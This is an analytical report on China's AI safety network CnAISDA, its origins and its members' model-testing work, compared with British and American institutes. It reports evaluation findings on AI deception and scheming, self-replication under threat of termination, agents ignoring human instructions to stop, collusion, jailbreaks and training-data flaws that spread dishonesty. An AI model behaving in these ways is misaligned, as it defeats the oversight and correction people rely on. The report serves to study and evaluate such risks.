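Several institutions could plausibly have filled the role. Elmgren and Guest credited three of them, CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI, with all three of the functions they looked for. ChinaTalk, in November, named seven people who might lead or help to run a Chinese institute:

- Andrew Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua
- Huang Tiejun of BAAI
- Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory
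- Yang Yaodong of Peking University
- Zeng Yi of the Institute of Automation
- Gao Wen of Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed research centre

Six of the seven worked at institutions that joined CnAISDA three months later. The exception was Gao, whose laboratory has close links to the Chinese military. ChinaTalk thought those links could make his involvement awkward for work with foreigners. The founders may have gathered the main contenders, but the overlap would look much the same if they had invited the best-known people in a small field.

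It is harder to show that the institutions were bidding against each other. In October 2024 Elmgren and Guest wrote that the new city bodies "may be positioning themselves" for official recognition. A month later, in ChinaTalk, they described them as "already not-so-subtly vying" for promotion. In June 2025, with Singer, they wrote that several groups "appeared to be making bids". Their interviews may well justify the firmer wording, but the public evidence consists of names, websites and Beijing-AISI's meeting with the British. No application or proposal to the central government has come to light.

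The omission of both city bodies is a more serious problem for the idea that the coalition was meant to satisfy rival claimants, since these two had advertised their claims most openly. However, the people and institutions behind them did join. Zeng and Wei, the director and deputy director of Beijing-AISI, both appeared among CnAISDA's experts, and the Institute of Automation and CAICT, where they hold their other posts, are members. So is the Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of the two partners behind the Shanghai body.

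The founders may have wanted only national institutions, but that would make BAAI an odd member, since it gets money from the Beijing city government as well as the science ministry. Perhaps they preferred not to admit a body that already called itself an AI safety institute, because foreigners might have mistaken it for China's official one. This is a guess, but it would fit a coalition meant to have no obvious leader.

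#### The cost of choosing one

Giving one institution the national title would have brought it foreign visitors, standing with the ministries and perhaps money, while its rivals got none of these. Singer and colleagues expect CnAISDA to have most of its effect through the political capital its members and experts gain from it. A single chosen institution would presumably have kept most of that capital.

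But China's leaders do create single agencies when they want them, even at the expense of powerful organisations. In 2023 they set up the National Data Administration to promote the use of data in the economy. Sheehan writes that it took some power over data from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which had led data policy but concentrated on regulation. The CAC is more powerful than any member of CnAISDA. In the same year, the party revived a central commission on science and technology and made the science ministry its office, and the ministry gave up some of its lesser responsibilities. The leaders could therefore have created a single AI safety agency too, even if that disappointed a few laboratories.

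China's leaders can make choices that impose losses, but they do so for goals they care about a great deal, such as economic growth. A safety institute was probably not one of those goals in 2024. Without a decision from the top, lower-level officials had to find an arrangement that nobody important would oppose. This would also explain why CnAISDA received so little. The National Data Administration became an agency with a director and a mandate, whereas CnAISDA, which reportedly comes under the same planning commission, started with no known director or budget.

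The first head of the National Data Administration came from the CAC, which Sheehan thinks may have been a political compromise. If so, the government had already used an appointment to compensate a losing agency. It could have done the same here by making Beijing-AISI the national institute and giving its rivals the deputy posts. There was a precedent for this, since Beijing-AISI already had a deputy from CAICT.

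#### Whether the coalition avoided the choice

The association had hardly any functions to give out, so no member received one that another member wanted. Members kept their own work and gained a shared title.

The seats were still distributed unevenly. Tsinghua, as the association's centre, came closest to winning. The industry ministry has two think tanks in the coalition, while the CAC, the main AI regulator, has no organisation in it. The CAC's standards committee, TC260, is missing even though ChinaTalk called it the clear frontrunner for foreigners who wanted to talk about Chinese standards. TC260 may have been an unsuitable member because it is a committee within the national standards body. The CAC may also not have wanted to take part, or it may have lost the contest that Sheehan describes.

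China could also have avoided choosing among the candidates by founding a new institute, as Britain and the United States did. A new institute could have hired people from Tsinghua, BAAI and CAICT without favoring any of them. Apart from the time this would have taken, the argument about rival laboratories does not explain why China did not do it.

Competition between agencies explains the choice better. A new institute would have needed a ministry or commission to run it, and its staff and budget would have made it worth controlling. An association outside the formal government, with no known budget, gave agencies less to compete for. If reports that it answers to the National Development and Reform Commission are right, one agency did gain control, though of something less valuable than an institute.

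### Other explanations

#### Keeping domestic rules flexible

Singer and colleagues also argue that the design leaves the party more freedom over domestic policy. By not naming one body as responsible for frontier AI safety, the government can decide later who should do the work, and Chinese developers face no new binding requirements in the meantime. This fits the direction of China's generative AI regulation, whose final version, in July 2023, was less restrictive than the draft and called for equal emphasis on development and safety.

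An institute would not have had to restrict anyone, though. The British and American institutes test models but cannot block them. Chinese companies already had to follow the CAC's much heavier rules on registration and testing, so a voluntary institute would have added little to their burden. Concordia AI counted 238 registrations of public chatbots and image generators in 2024, and 302 since the regulation passed.

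China's registration tests for AI models mainly concern political content, discrimination and similar matters. An institute that tested, for example, whether models could help someone make biological weapons might have found a problem that officials would then have had to deal with. A government that wanted to concentrate on growth had some reason to avoid such tests.

China's wish to keep its rules flexible mostly explains why CnAISDA has no mandate to test models. It does not explain why the association has eight members, because a single small office of diplomats with no laboratory would have left the rules just as flexible.

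#### Using expertise that already existed

Fu Ying gave a version of this explanation in Paris, when she presented the network as a way to include everyone already working on AI safety. It is the only reason anyone close to CnAISDA is known to have given publicly. However, a founder would also give this explanation if the real reason was that the candidates could not agree, since a founder would be unlikely to disclose that at an international summit.

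China already had expertise in AI safety. Concordia AI's database for 2024 contained more than 40 Chinese safety evaluations, and at least three government-backed research institutions had published tests for frontier risks. In August 2025, IAPS added a note to its survey observing that the survey had already described most of CnAISDA's members.

Membership only roughly matches expertise. Four of the eight members have their own entries in Elmgren and Guest's survey: BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and, if its Institute for AI International Governance counts, Tsinghua. Elmgren and Guest deliberately left out most academic groups, which may be why Peking University has no entry. But CCID joined with little background in AI, while TC260 did not join, although it had written much of China's technical guidance on testing.

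China also did not need a network to use its existing expertise. Before the launch, ChinaTalk wrote that a Chinese institute might either combine the existing bodies into a consortium or draw on them for staff and ideas. Britain's institute hires people trained elsewhere, and a Chinese institute could have done the same unless the members refused to let their best people go. In that case, the reason for choosing a network would again be rivalry among the members.

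#### Avoiding embarrassment

ChinaTalk suggested in November 2024, as a reason for delay, that it would be humiliating for China to copy a Western type of institute to join a Western-led club and then not be invited. DigiChina reported that observers were wondering, among other things, whether officials had feared this outcome.

The explanation also fits the choice of a network. An association of universities and think tanks puts less of the government's prestige at risk than a national institute opened by a minister, because foreigners who ignore it are ignoring professors rather than the government. The government also let academics announce the association in Paris while the official delegation kept quiet, which is consistent with this explanation. The international network has not admitted China since, so the caution would have been sensible, though events in 2026 cannot show what officials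 were thinking in 2024.

However, the founders presented CnAISDA as China's counterpart at an official side event of a summit attended by many foreign governments, which suggests that they weren't trying to keep it deniable. Officials worried about embarrassment could have delayed again, or quietly promoted Beijing-AISI and let it seek contacts abroad under the city's name.

A related motive, the wish to look distinct, is more convincing. ChinaTalk argued that China wanted to lead in AI governance and would not look like a leader if it imitated Britain and the United States, so a Chinese institute would have to look different enough to count as China's own contribution. A "development and safety" network is visibly unlike the British institute. Looking different conflicts somewhat with the need for a recognisable counterpart, but CnAISDA's founders seem to have wanted both.

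#### Following Canada, France and India

Singer and colleagues write that CnAISDA "follows the approach" of Canada, France and India in bringing existing organisations together. The approaches are similar, but China is unlikely to have got the idea from France or India, which both announced their bodies in January 2025. The Chinese name with "research network" in it was already on Zeng's slide in September 2024, and Zeng had announced another network that June.

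A name is not a design, so this is not conclusive. Someone could have called a planned institute a network, or the form could have changed several times before February. Canada is also harder to rule out, because ChinaTalk already counted it among the countries with an institute in November 2024, and its plans may have been known abroad earlier. (ChinaTalk counted France too, so the French announcement in January may not have been the first that foreigners heard of it.)

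The January announcements may still have helped settle the matter. If some officials worried that foreigners would not accept a loose coalition as a safety institute, the two governments hosting the Paris summit had just shown that a country could present one without ridicule. Their example could have made an existing Chinese plan more respectable without having inspired it.

### Interviews, inference and missing records

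The evidence for the contest is stronger than the evidence for any explanation of its result. Sheehan reports what people told him, and Singer and colleagues conducted dozens of interviews, but neither source cites an informant for the claim that officials chose a network to avoid choosing among the contenders. The four accounts are also weaker evidence than four independent ones would be, because their writers are closely connected. Elmgren and Guest wrote both the IAPS survey and the ChinaTalk article, then co-wrote the 2025 study with Singer, and Sheehan commented on a draft of that study.

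The most useful document would be the paper officials relied on when they approved CnAISDA, including its list of the alternatives they rejected. The table lists the current evidence for each explanation and what that paper should contain if the explanation is correct.

| Explanation | Present basis | What the approval paper should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a choice among rivals | Interviews for the competition (Sheehan, Singer and colleagues); inference for the link to the design | Competing proposals, or objections from agencies to each other's candidates |
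| Keeping domestic rules flexible | Inference by Singer and colleagues | A decision to withhold testing or supervisory powers |
| Using existing expertise | Fu Ying's public statement; comparison of the members with the IAPS survey | A review of what each member could do, with reasons for including CCID |
| Avoiding embarrassment | Speculation in ChinaTalk before the launch, extended here to the design | Discussion of what would happen if the foreign institutes refused to deal with it |
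| Following other countries | Resemblance noted by Singer and colleagues; the dates count against France and India | References to foreign models, in a draft earlier than Zeng's slide |

Such a paper may never become public, and it might leave out the less respectable reasons. Some smaller records would be easier to find and nearly as informative. If Zeng's September slide listed the same eight members, the coalition existed in outline before most of the autumn's debate. If it listed Zeng's own organisations, the slide was a bid on their behalf. Letters inviting institutions to join would show whether Beijing-AISI and TC260 declined or were never invited.

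The claim about the condition for an invitation may be the easiest to check, because half of those conversations took place outside China. American officials who planned the San Francisco meeting would know whether they set such a condition and whether a standalone Chinese institute would have met it.

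## What the member institutions can test

The best-documented testing inside CnAISDA comes from two of its eight members. The Shanghai AI Laboratory tests Chinese and foreign models for catastrophic risks and describes its methods in long technical reports. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, tests Chinese companies' products and usually does not say which model got which result.

The word *anquan* covers two very different kinds of test. One checks whether a model breaks Chinese law or departs from official values, for example by producing politically sensitive text. The other checks whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by copying itself onto other computers. A model can do well on one and badly on the other, so a good "safety" result means little unless you know which kind of test produced it.

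### The Shanghai framework

In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a method for deciding how much caution a model requires. A companion report, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), explains the method and applies it to 18 models.

In this method, evaluators first ask what environment the model would operate in, who or what would be the source of the threat, and which capabilities would make a given harm possible. For a cyberattack, the environment might be a network of hijacked computers, the source a criminal group, and the capability the skill to find and exploit flaws in software. The evaluators combine the answers into concrete scenarios. They then set a red line at outcomes that nobody should accept and, as an early warning, a yellow line at scenarios that could lead to those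 outcomes.

The lines divide models into three zones, each with its own rule:

- Green: the developer can deploy the model routinely and should keep monitoring it.
- Yellow: the developer should strengthen the safeguards and control the deployment.
- Red: the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until the risk has come down.

These were the kind of red lines and early warnings that CnAISDA's Paris initiative had called for five months earlier, but the laboratory proposed them under its own name and with a partner from outside the network.

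The lines refer to outcomes and scenarios, but tests produce scores, so someone has to judge which score puts a model over a line. For biology and chemistry, the laboratory wrote that it could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone, and that a firmer conclusion would need detailed work on how an attacker might proceed. A developer who wanted to avoid the yellow zone's restrictions could argue about an inconclusive result like this for a long time.

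### Eighteen models in seven risk areas

The laboratory tested 13 models with downloadable weights and five closed ones. Eight of the 18 were Chinese, all from Alibaba or DeepSeek, and the other ten came from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. None crossed a red line. In February 2026, a second report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), updated five of the seven risk areas using 13 newer models.

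| Risk area | Result in July 2025 | Change in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No model crossed the yellow line | 17 harder attack scenarios |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow zone possible for most models | No update |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models in the yellow zone | Newer reasoning models much more persuasive |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | New test of how bad training data spreads dishonesty |
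| Uncontrolled AI research and development | No model crossed the yellow line | New tests of agents that change their own memory and tools |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | New scenario in which the agent faces termination |
| Collusion between agents | No zone assigned | No update |

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. The laboratory assigns no zone to collusion because it treats collusion as a risk of whole systems, which it cannot infer from a single model's abilities.

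For one of its cyber tests, the laboratory used CyBench, a public collection of forty professional-level hacking exercises. The model gets a sandboxed computer with hacking tools, internet access and permission to install more software. It examines the target, acts, observes the result and tries again. It succeeds if it finds a "flag", a hidden string of text that it could reach only by breaking in. The test measures how much a model could help someone who already knows something about hacking.

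The laboratory and researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences developed PACEbench, a harder test of whether a model could carry out a whole attack by itself. It can present the model with several computers without revealing which are vulnerable, require it to chain exploits, or add real defences. According to a summary of the first results in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, seven leading models could exploit some single flaws but did much worse with several computers, and none got past a real firewall.

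Liu and colleagues enlarged PACEbench to 32 environments. On the CyBench exercises, they found that models solved easy and medium tasks quickly but failed at tasks that needed long planning or complicated reverse engineering. The models also tended to succeed at the first attempt or not at all, because they were poor at correcting their mistakes. These results cover models available by 31 January 2026, so a regulator should not rely on them for later models.

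#### Scores, software and access

The laboratory also measured the models' general abilities, partly with Inspect, an open-source program from Britain's AISI for testing models, including agents that use tools. It used Inspect to run GAIA, a set of 165 practical questions that require web browsing, file handling and similar steps, and USACO, a set of 307 problems from an American programming olympiad. For coding, mathematics and the other general abilities, it used OpenCompass, another open-source platform. Anyone can download Inspect, so its use in Shanghai is not evidence of contact with the British institute. But because both use it, either side could rerun some of the other's tests without rebuilding them.

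The laboratory combined such results into a single capability score, and the way it did so limits what the score can be used for. On each benchmark, the best of the tested models gets 1, the worst gets 0, and the rest fall in proportion between them:

$$s^{norm} = \frac{s - s_{min}}{s_{max} - s_{min}}$$

General benchmarks make up half of the capability score, and benchmarks for the particular risk area make up the other half. On GAIA, OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest, with 61.2 per cent, and Meta's smallest Llama scored lowest, with 4.9. On a scale where the lowest result is 0 and the highest is 1, DeepSeek-R1's 50.3 per cent becomes about 0.81. If a new model with 90 per cent joined the list, DeepSeek-R1 would drop to about 0.53 without having changed. Such a score can rank a given set of models, but it would work poorly as a fixed threshold, because a dangerous model could look safer whenever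 a more capable one appeared.

The laboratory accessed closed models only through their developers' commercial APIs. It had eight Nvidia A100 chips for running models itself and used outside providers for DeepSeek's models and the largest Llama model. This was enough to test models after release, but it gave the laboratory no access to closed models before release or to versions without safeguards. Both kinds of access matter for judging the worst a model could do.

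Neither report covers a model of the laboratory's own, although it builds them. The February list also has no DeepSeek model, whereas the July list had two. (The introduction to the February list still mentions DeepSeek, apparently carried over from the earlier text.)

#### The laboratory's work in 2026

The February report gives more attention to countermeasures. Liu and colleagues describe a training method that reduced shifts in models' opinions under persuasion by up to 62.36 per cent without harming their general abilities. They also set an attacking red team against a defending blue team in repeated rounds, which improved the repair of software flaws.

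Models became dishonest even on unrelated subjects when only 1 to 5 per cent of the data used for their further training was flawed. Reducing the share of bad examples helped a little. Agents that stored their experiences or built their own tools picked up unsafe shortcuts, and reminders to behave safely gave only superficial protection. But agents that interacted on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not seem to become less safe.

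The overview table in the July report assigned a zone to each kind of test, but the one in the February report has no column for zones. This makes it harder to tell whether newer models have moved closer to the thresholds, and allowing that comparison is one of the main reasons to fix thresholds in advance.

At CnAISDA's workshop in July 2026, Xu Jia of the Shanghai laboratory presented a "Safety Capability Maturity Model". Maturity models usually grade an organisation's procedures rather than its products, so this one may be meant to assess developers.

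### CAICT's evaluations

CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024 and recruits companies through an industry alliance, AIIA. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of political scientist Jeff Ding's ChinAI newsletter, describes the 2026 procedure. CAICT publishes an invitation, companies register their products, and the tests take place in June and July. CAICT then issues certificates and publicises results.

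The invitation covers much more than language models. Four of its five categories cover the safety of AI systems, development platforms, applications such as AI smartphones, and AI infrastructure. The fifth covers the use of AI to improve security. Some tests measure usefulness as much as danger. One assesses how well agents automate security work, and another assesses how much coding an AI can do autonomously.

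Registration gives CAICT access to products that an outside laboratory might never see. But companies choose what to submit, and a company that expects an embarrassing result can stay away. The certificate and anonymity both give companies a reason to take part. CAICT can test open-weight models without waiting for companies to submit them.

#### The 2025 rounds

The first update of 2025, on 8 May, dealt only with hallucination, the tendency of models to present false statements as fact. All fifteen models CAICT tested had hallucination rates above 10 per cent, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The 2024 benchmark had covered more ambitious topics, such as "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity".

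Ding concluded that the benchmark had shrunk, then corrected himself in ChinAI after finding that CAICT had also tested coding models. In July 2025, CAICT had rated nine models from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu (now Z.AI) and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model a "controllable" risk, three low risk, nine medium and two high. But Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* still describes the published results for 2025 as narrower than the 2024 framework, since they covered only hallucination and coding.

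CAICT published the coding results in full that November. It had tested whether models would write harmful code from a description, rewrite existing code for a harmful purpose, and explain code correctly. Concordia AI reports the main figures:

- People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts.
- 9.5 per cent of outputs could do real harm without any changes.
- Models refused fewer than 40 per cent of requests that used advanced tricks to get around their safeguards.
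- Models resisted 53.7 per cent of the tasks that asked them to rewrite code maliciously.

These figures are more worrying than the Shanghai laboratory's July 2025 finding that no model had crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks, but they do not contradict it. CAICT tested whether a model would give a novice something harmful, while the laboratory tested whether models could solve hard exercises or complete realistic attacks. A model can readily write crude malware and still be unable to break into a defended network.

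In another test, CAICT and the technology company Ant Group examined the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 writes before its answers. They found sensitive categories of content in 6 per cent of cases and called this a new type of content risk. CAICT also reported that one unnamed Chinese reasoning model produced harmful content at a rate 200 per cent higher when users tried to induce it. This is a tripling, but without the original rate a reader cannot tell whether it rose from 1 to 3 per cent or from 20 to 60 per cent.

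CAICT's priorities help explain the emphasis on code. Its November report ranks risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Loss of control over very advanced AI gets a "medium-low" priority because CAICT considers it extremely severe but unlikely in the near term. The report still recommends monitoring and technical preparation for it. The report does not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. This surprised Concordia AI because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had earlier stressed their importance.

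#### The 2026 rounds

On 10 February 2026 CAICT released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0. The original version covered harmful content, resistance to attacks and the safety of applications. The new one adds three areas, according to Concordia AI:

- Frontier safety, which includes self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous domains.
- Safety in particular sectors, such as energy, finance and transport.
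- The safety of agents and the platforms that run them.

In the first results of the year, agents on phones and other personal devices rarely produced harmful text, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. This suggests that developers had worked harder on preventing harmful text than on preventing harmful actions.

CAICT's plans for the first half of 2026 included only some of the new areas. A benchmark can list deception and loss of control for years before anyone publishes a result on them, so the changes in version 2 are better evidence of CAICT's current priorities than of what it can measure.

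CAICT can also find and fix flaws in AI software. With researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University, it disclosed a vulnerability in OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread rapidly in China in early 2026, and published a patch.

### Tsinghua and the other members

Tsinghua is at the centre of CnAISDA, but its testing is less well documented than CAICT's or the Shanghai laboratory's. Andrew Yao presented Tsinghua's safety benchmark and automated evaluation system at the July 2026 workshop, where he divided frontier risks into misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion". The last presumably means that people's thinking deteriorates as they rely on AI, which few safety benchmarks are designed to measure.

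Yao also argued that trust depends on open methods, shared standards and reproducible evaluations. But Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance does not say in its account of the talks which models his team tested, how the automated system works or what the results were. An automated evaluator usually uses one AI model to question another or grade its answers, so it would help to know how often human experts agree with the evaluator.

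Tsinghua IIIS's *IIIS Academic Newsletter* (2026) summarizes six months of research at the institute Yao directs. Its contents page lists three pages on AI safety and thirteen on robotics and embodied AI. Page counts are a crude measure of the scale of the work, and other parts of Tsinghua also work on safety. One team worked with Ant Group on a security framework for OpenClaw that covers five layers of the agent.

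Peking University contributes research on how models fail. According to ChinAI, one group there found that DeepSeek-R1 could get stuck in endless reasoning. Both a short question about the distance between two paths in a tree and a string of random garbled characters triggered the problem. An attacker could use this flaw to waste a company's computing power, though it would not help anyone build a weapon. The university also led *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, a paper to which Concordia AI staff contributed.

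The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has done red-teaming with Singapore. In red-teaming, testers try to make a model misbehave. The method is good at finding unexpected failures, but its results depend on the testers' skill and persistence, so they are harder to compare across models than benchmark scores.

The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute's work is difficult to separate from the Tsinghua institute's, since Yao leads both. CCID is known to have promoted AI safety commitments, but not to have done any testing. In July 2025 it joined CAICT, Tsinghua and the Shanghai laboratory in presenting the companies' safety commitments, according to Secrss, a Chinese cybersecurity news site. CAICT, not CCID, said it would use testing to help put them into practice.

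The Institute of Automation does contribute evaluations, but they appear mainly under the name of Beijing-AISI, outside the network.

### What outsiders can reproduce

CAICT's November report finds that Chinese and foreign benchmarks use similar methods, but that foreign ones focus more on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones concentrate on compliance with domestic law, policy and values. CAICT's own content tests partly check for such compliance. The seven areas in the Shanghai laboratory's reports do not include politically sensitive speech.

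Other researchers could repeat much of the Shanghai laboratory's work because it lists the exact model versions, and many of its tests use public benchmarks and open-source software. To repeat the scenarios the laboratory designed itself, they would also need its code and prompts. Some of the closed models may no longer be available, which would make old results harder to check.

CAICT publishes categories, averages and ratings, which can show that Chinese coding models have a problem. But customers cannot use them to identify and avoid the two high-risk models, and researchers cannot use them to check why those models got that rating. The 6 per cent figure is for a named model, DeepSeek-R1, but a reader would still need the list of sensitive categories and the questions to reproduce it. The members have therefore published more reusable material on catastrophic risk than on politically sensitive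 content, even though Chinese regulators care more about politically sensitive content.

Secrecy is sometimes justified for both kinds of test. A detailed set of questions about making pathogens could be dangerous, and companies could train their models to pass a test whose questions they knew. A list of forbidden political topics would be sensitive because it would show what the authorities want to suppress. An evaluator can still publish its scoring method, the number of questions and the names of the models it tested.

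### Testing outside the network

#### Beijing-AISI

Beijing-AISI published its main benchmark, *ForesightSafety Bench*, in February 2026. Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used it to test 22 models and released it on a public code-sharing site. Eighteen of the 21 authors also belong to a laboratory at the Institute of Automation, so the work draws heavily on a CnAISDA member. Zeng Yi, Beijing-AISI's director, is the last author.

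The benchmark has 94 categories of risk, ranging from privacy, hate speech and sexual content to self-replication, loss of control and the use of AI in hospitals or finance. It contains tens of thousands of data points, an average of a few hundred per category. The researchers tested the models with ordinary prompts, then repeated the tests with five kinds of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards.

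Anthropic's Claude models did best overall, followed by DeepSeek's and OpenAI's. Nearly all models did well on basic content safety and much worse on agents, scientific knowledge, social manipulation and existential risks. Meta's Llama models seemed safe when questioned directly, but some jailbreaks made them fail several times as often or more. Some agents pursued their goals so persistently that they ignored human instructions to stop.

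Tong and colleagues also compared DeepSeek-V3.2 with a version that DeepSeek had optimised for long reasoning. The second version was more vulnerable on several measures, and they infer that better reasoning often makes models less safe. One pair of models is weak evidence for that, and DeepSeek may simply have put less effort into safety training for the second version.

Beijing-AISI criticises earlier benchmarks for concentrating on known hazards, and mentions the Shanghai laboratory's report among the previous work. The criticism doesn't fit that report very well, because it covers self-replication and collusion between agents, which are not everyday hazards. Beijing-AISI's benchmark has the advantages of being broader and available for others to download. The Shanghai laboratory describes its cyber tests in more detail and, at least in its first report, tied its results to decisions about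 deployment.

Beijing-AISI has also released a tool for auditing the security of OpenClaw, and it helped lead the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), to which CAICT and Peking University contributed. The report assesses how well 24 countries are prepared for frontier risks and relies on existing evaluations rather than new tests of models. World Internet Conference researchers found that most of the countries had made more progress in setting up institutions than in technical evaluation and verification. They recommend coordinating safety evaluations so that the evidence is comparable and others can review it.

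#### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in autumn 2025. The platform tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* describes it as the first platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks. Concordia AI says it wanted regular monitoring because developers' assessments of their own models are neither standardised nor independently verified, and occasional tests by outsiders do not track changes over time.

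CnAISDA's members mostly do not update their test results regularly. The Shanghai laboratory, for instance, did not update its biological and chemical results in February 2026, whereas Concordia AI's permanent programme covers both subjects.

In the platform's report for the first quarter of 2026, published in May, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July. On 12 August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. This is a strong reason not to assume that the Shanghai laboratory's mostly green and yellow results from 2025 describe current models.

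Concordia AI has some ties to the organisations it assesses. It describes itself as an independent social enterprise, but it co-wrote the Shanghai laboratory's framework. In November 2026 it also published a guide to managing the risks of open-weight models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), with staff of Z.AI, a developer that grew out of Tsinghua. The guide lists five contributors from Concordia AI and three from Z.AI. Such cooperation shows the evaluators how developers work in practice, but it also gives them a reason to stay on good terms with those developers.

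The August increase came less than four weeks after the launch of version 2.0 of the platform. It may mean that newer models are much more dangerous, that version 2.0 measures danger differently, or both. Scoring the same older models under both versions would show how much of the increase comes from the new method.

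## Whether the network adds technical capacity

Several CnAISDA members could test AI models before they joined, so their tests do not show that the association adds technical capacity. Singer and colleagues and Asia Society both write that the association does not test models itself, and neither describes an evaluation published in the association's name. These sources are not independent, because Asia Society's footnote cites Singer and colleagues' study and an account of the launch.

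A body's in-house capacity is what it can use without asking a member or contractor. For a safety institute, this means specialist staff, computing power, access to unreleased models and classified knowledge, shared methods, and continuity from one test to the next. A network could in theory improve any of these by pooling what its members have or by obtaining something no member could get alone.

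### Staff and computing power

CnAISDA has no known staff of its own, so it can add expertise only by bringing its members' people together. Members did not need the association to collaborate. For example, the Shanghai AI Laboratory built its PACEbench hacking test with outside partners and without using the association's name.

A permanent team matters most for tests that are hard to build and run. For example, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones" (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The simulation has about 20 computers and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the whole path in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5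 steps. The simulation has no active defenders, so finishing it shows that a model can attack small, weakly defended systems, but not that it could break into a well-guarded company.

Such tests also use a lot of computing power. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), so ten attempts could use a billion. Large open-weight models also need a lot of memory just to load. *GLM-5.3*, the latest flagship of the Beijing company Z.ai, has 753 billion parameters, according to its model card. At one byte each, they take up about 753 gigabytes. The eight Nvidia A100 chips that the Shanghai laboratory listed for its 2025 tests hold at most 640 gigabytes in total.

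The laboratory trains large models, so it must have more chips elsewhere, but its evaluators would have to compete for them with the training teams. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power. With chips that scarce, a shared pool reserved for safety tests would be a real contribution, but CnAISDA is not known to have one.

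### Unreleased models

The British and American institutes' clearest advantage over the network is their access to models. CAISI's agreements with five American developers are voluntary, but they give it more access than paying customers get. In the joint test, the institutes ran closed American models with the surrounding safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. With Kimi K3, they could run only a selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

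Britain's institute has also tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to organisations it trusted, so the institute must have had special permission. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives results from the institute's 95 narrow hacking tasks. On the expert-level tasks, Mythos Preview passed 68.6 per cent on average and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 per cent.

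The Trump administration began to build a wider system of early access with an executive order on 2 June 2026. According to Asia Society, national security agencies will work with CAISI on a classified benchmark of hacking ability. If a model scores high enough, it becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks its developer for up to 30 days of access before release, which the developer can refuse. The process focuses on cyberattacks, so a model dangerous mainly in biology might not qualify.

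Nothing comparable is publicly known about CnAISDA. Asia Society believes CnAISDA has good relations with the leading Chinese developers, but finds no sign of testers working closely inside those companies, as CAISI's do in America. CAICT can see some products early because companies register them for its tests, but it had that arrangement before it joined CnAISDA.

### Classified knowledge

Some dangers are hard to judge without secret knowledge. To tell whether a model's answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which details are correct and which of them are hard to find.

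The US Energy Department's nuclear security agency and the national laboratories provide that knowledge in their top-secret tests of Anthropic's models. As part of this work, the agency and Anthropic also developed classifiers, which are programs that detect dangerous nuclear content. They are sharing the method with other developers through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

China has nuclear weapons experts too, and Sheehan writes that its foreign intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security, takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities. It is unclear whether CnAISDA connects such people with those who test AI models. Asia Society finds that China's technical institutions appear to lack the links to cybersecurity and biosecurity bodies that would allow tests under classified conditions. This is weak evidence, because any such links would be secret.

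Singer and colleagues mention that one member, CCID, which is one of the industry ministry's two think tanks, also works for the military industry and offers it testing services. They do not report that CCID has tested AI models for that industry. If the security agencies wanted a partner among the eight members, they would probably choose a single institution rather than an association set up to talk to foreigners.

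### Shared methods

CnAISDA could add the most technical capacity by establishing common methods for rating models' risk, because this requires agreement more than money. The Shanghai laboratory sorts models into coloured zones, while CAICT rates them as controllable, low, medium or high risk, so a "yellow" rating from Shanghai can't be compared with a "medium" rating from CAICT.

The British and American institutes have a way of combining results from different tests. They put all the models on one scale with an approach inspired by item response theory, a branch of statistics that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. On the institutes' scale, a model that rates 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task:

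$$\frac{p_B/(1-p_B)}{p_A/(1-p_A)} = 10^{(\theta_B-\theta_A)/400}$$

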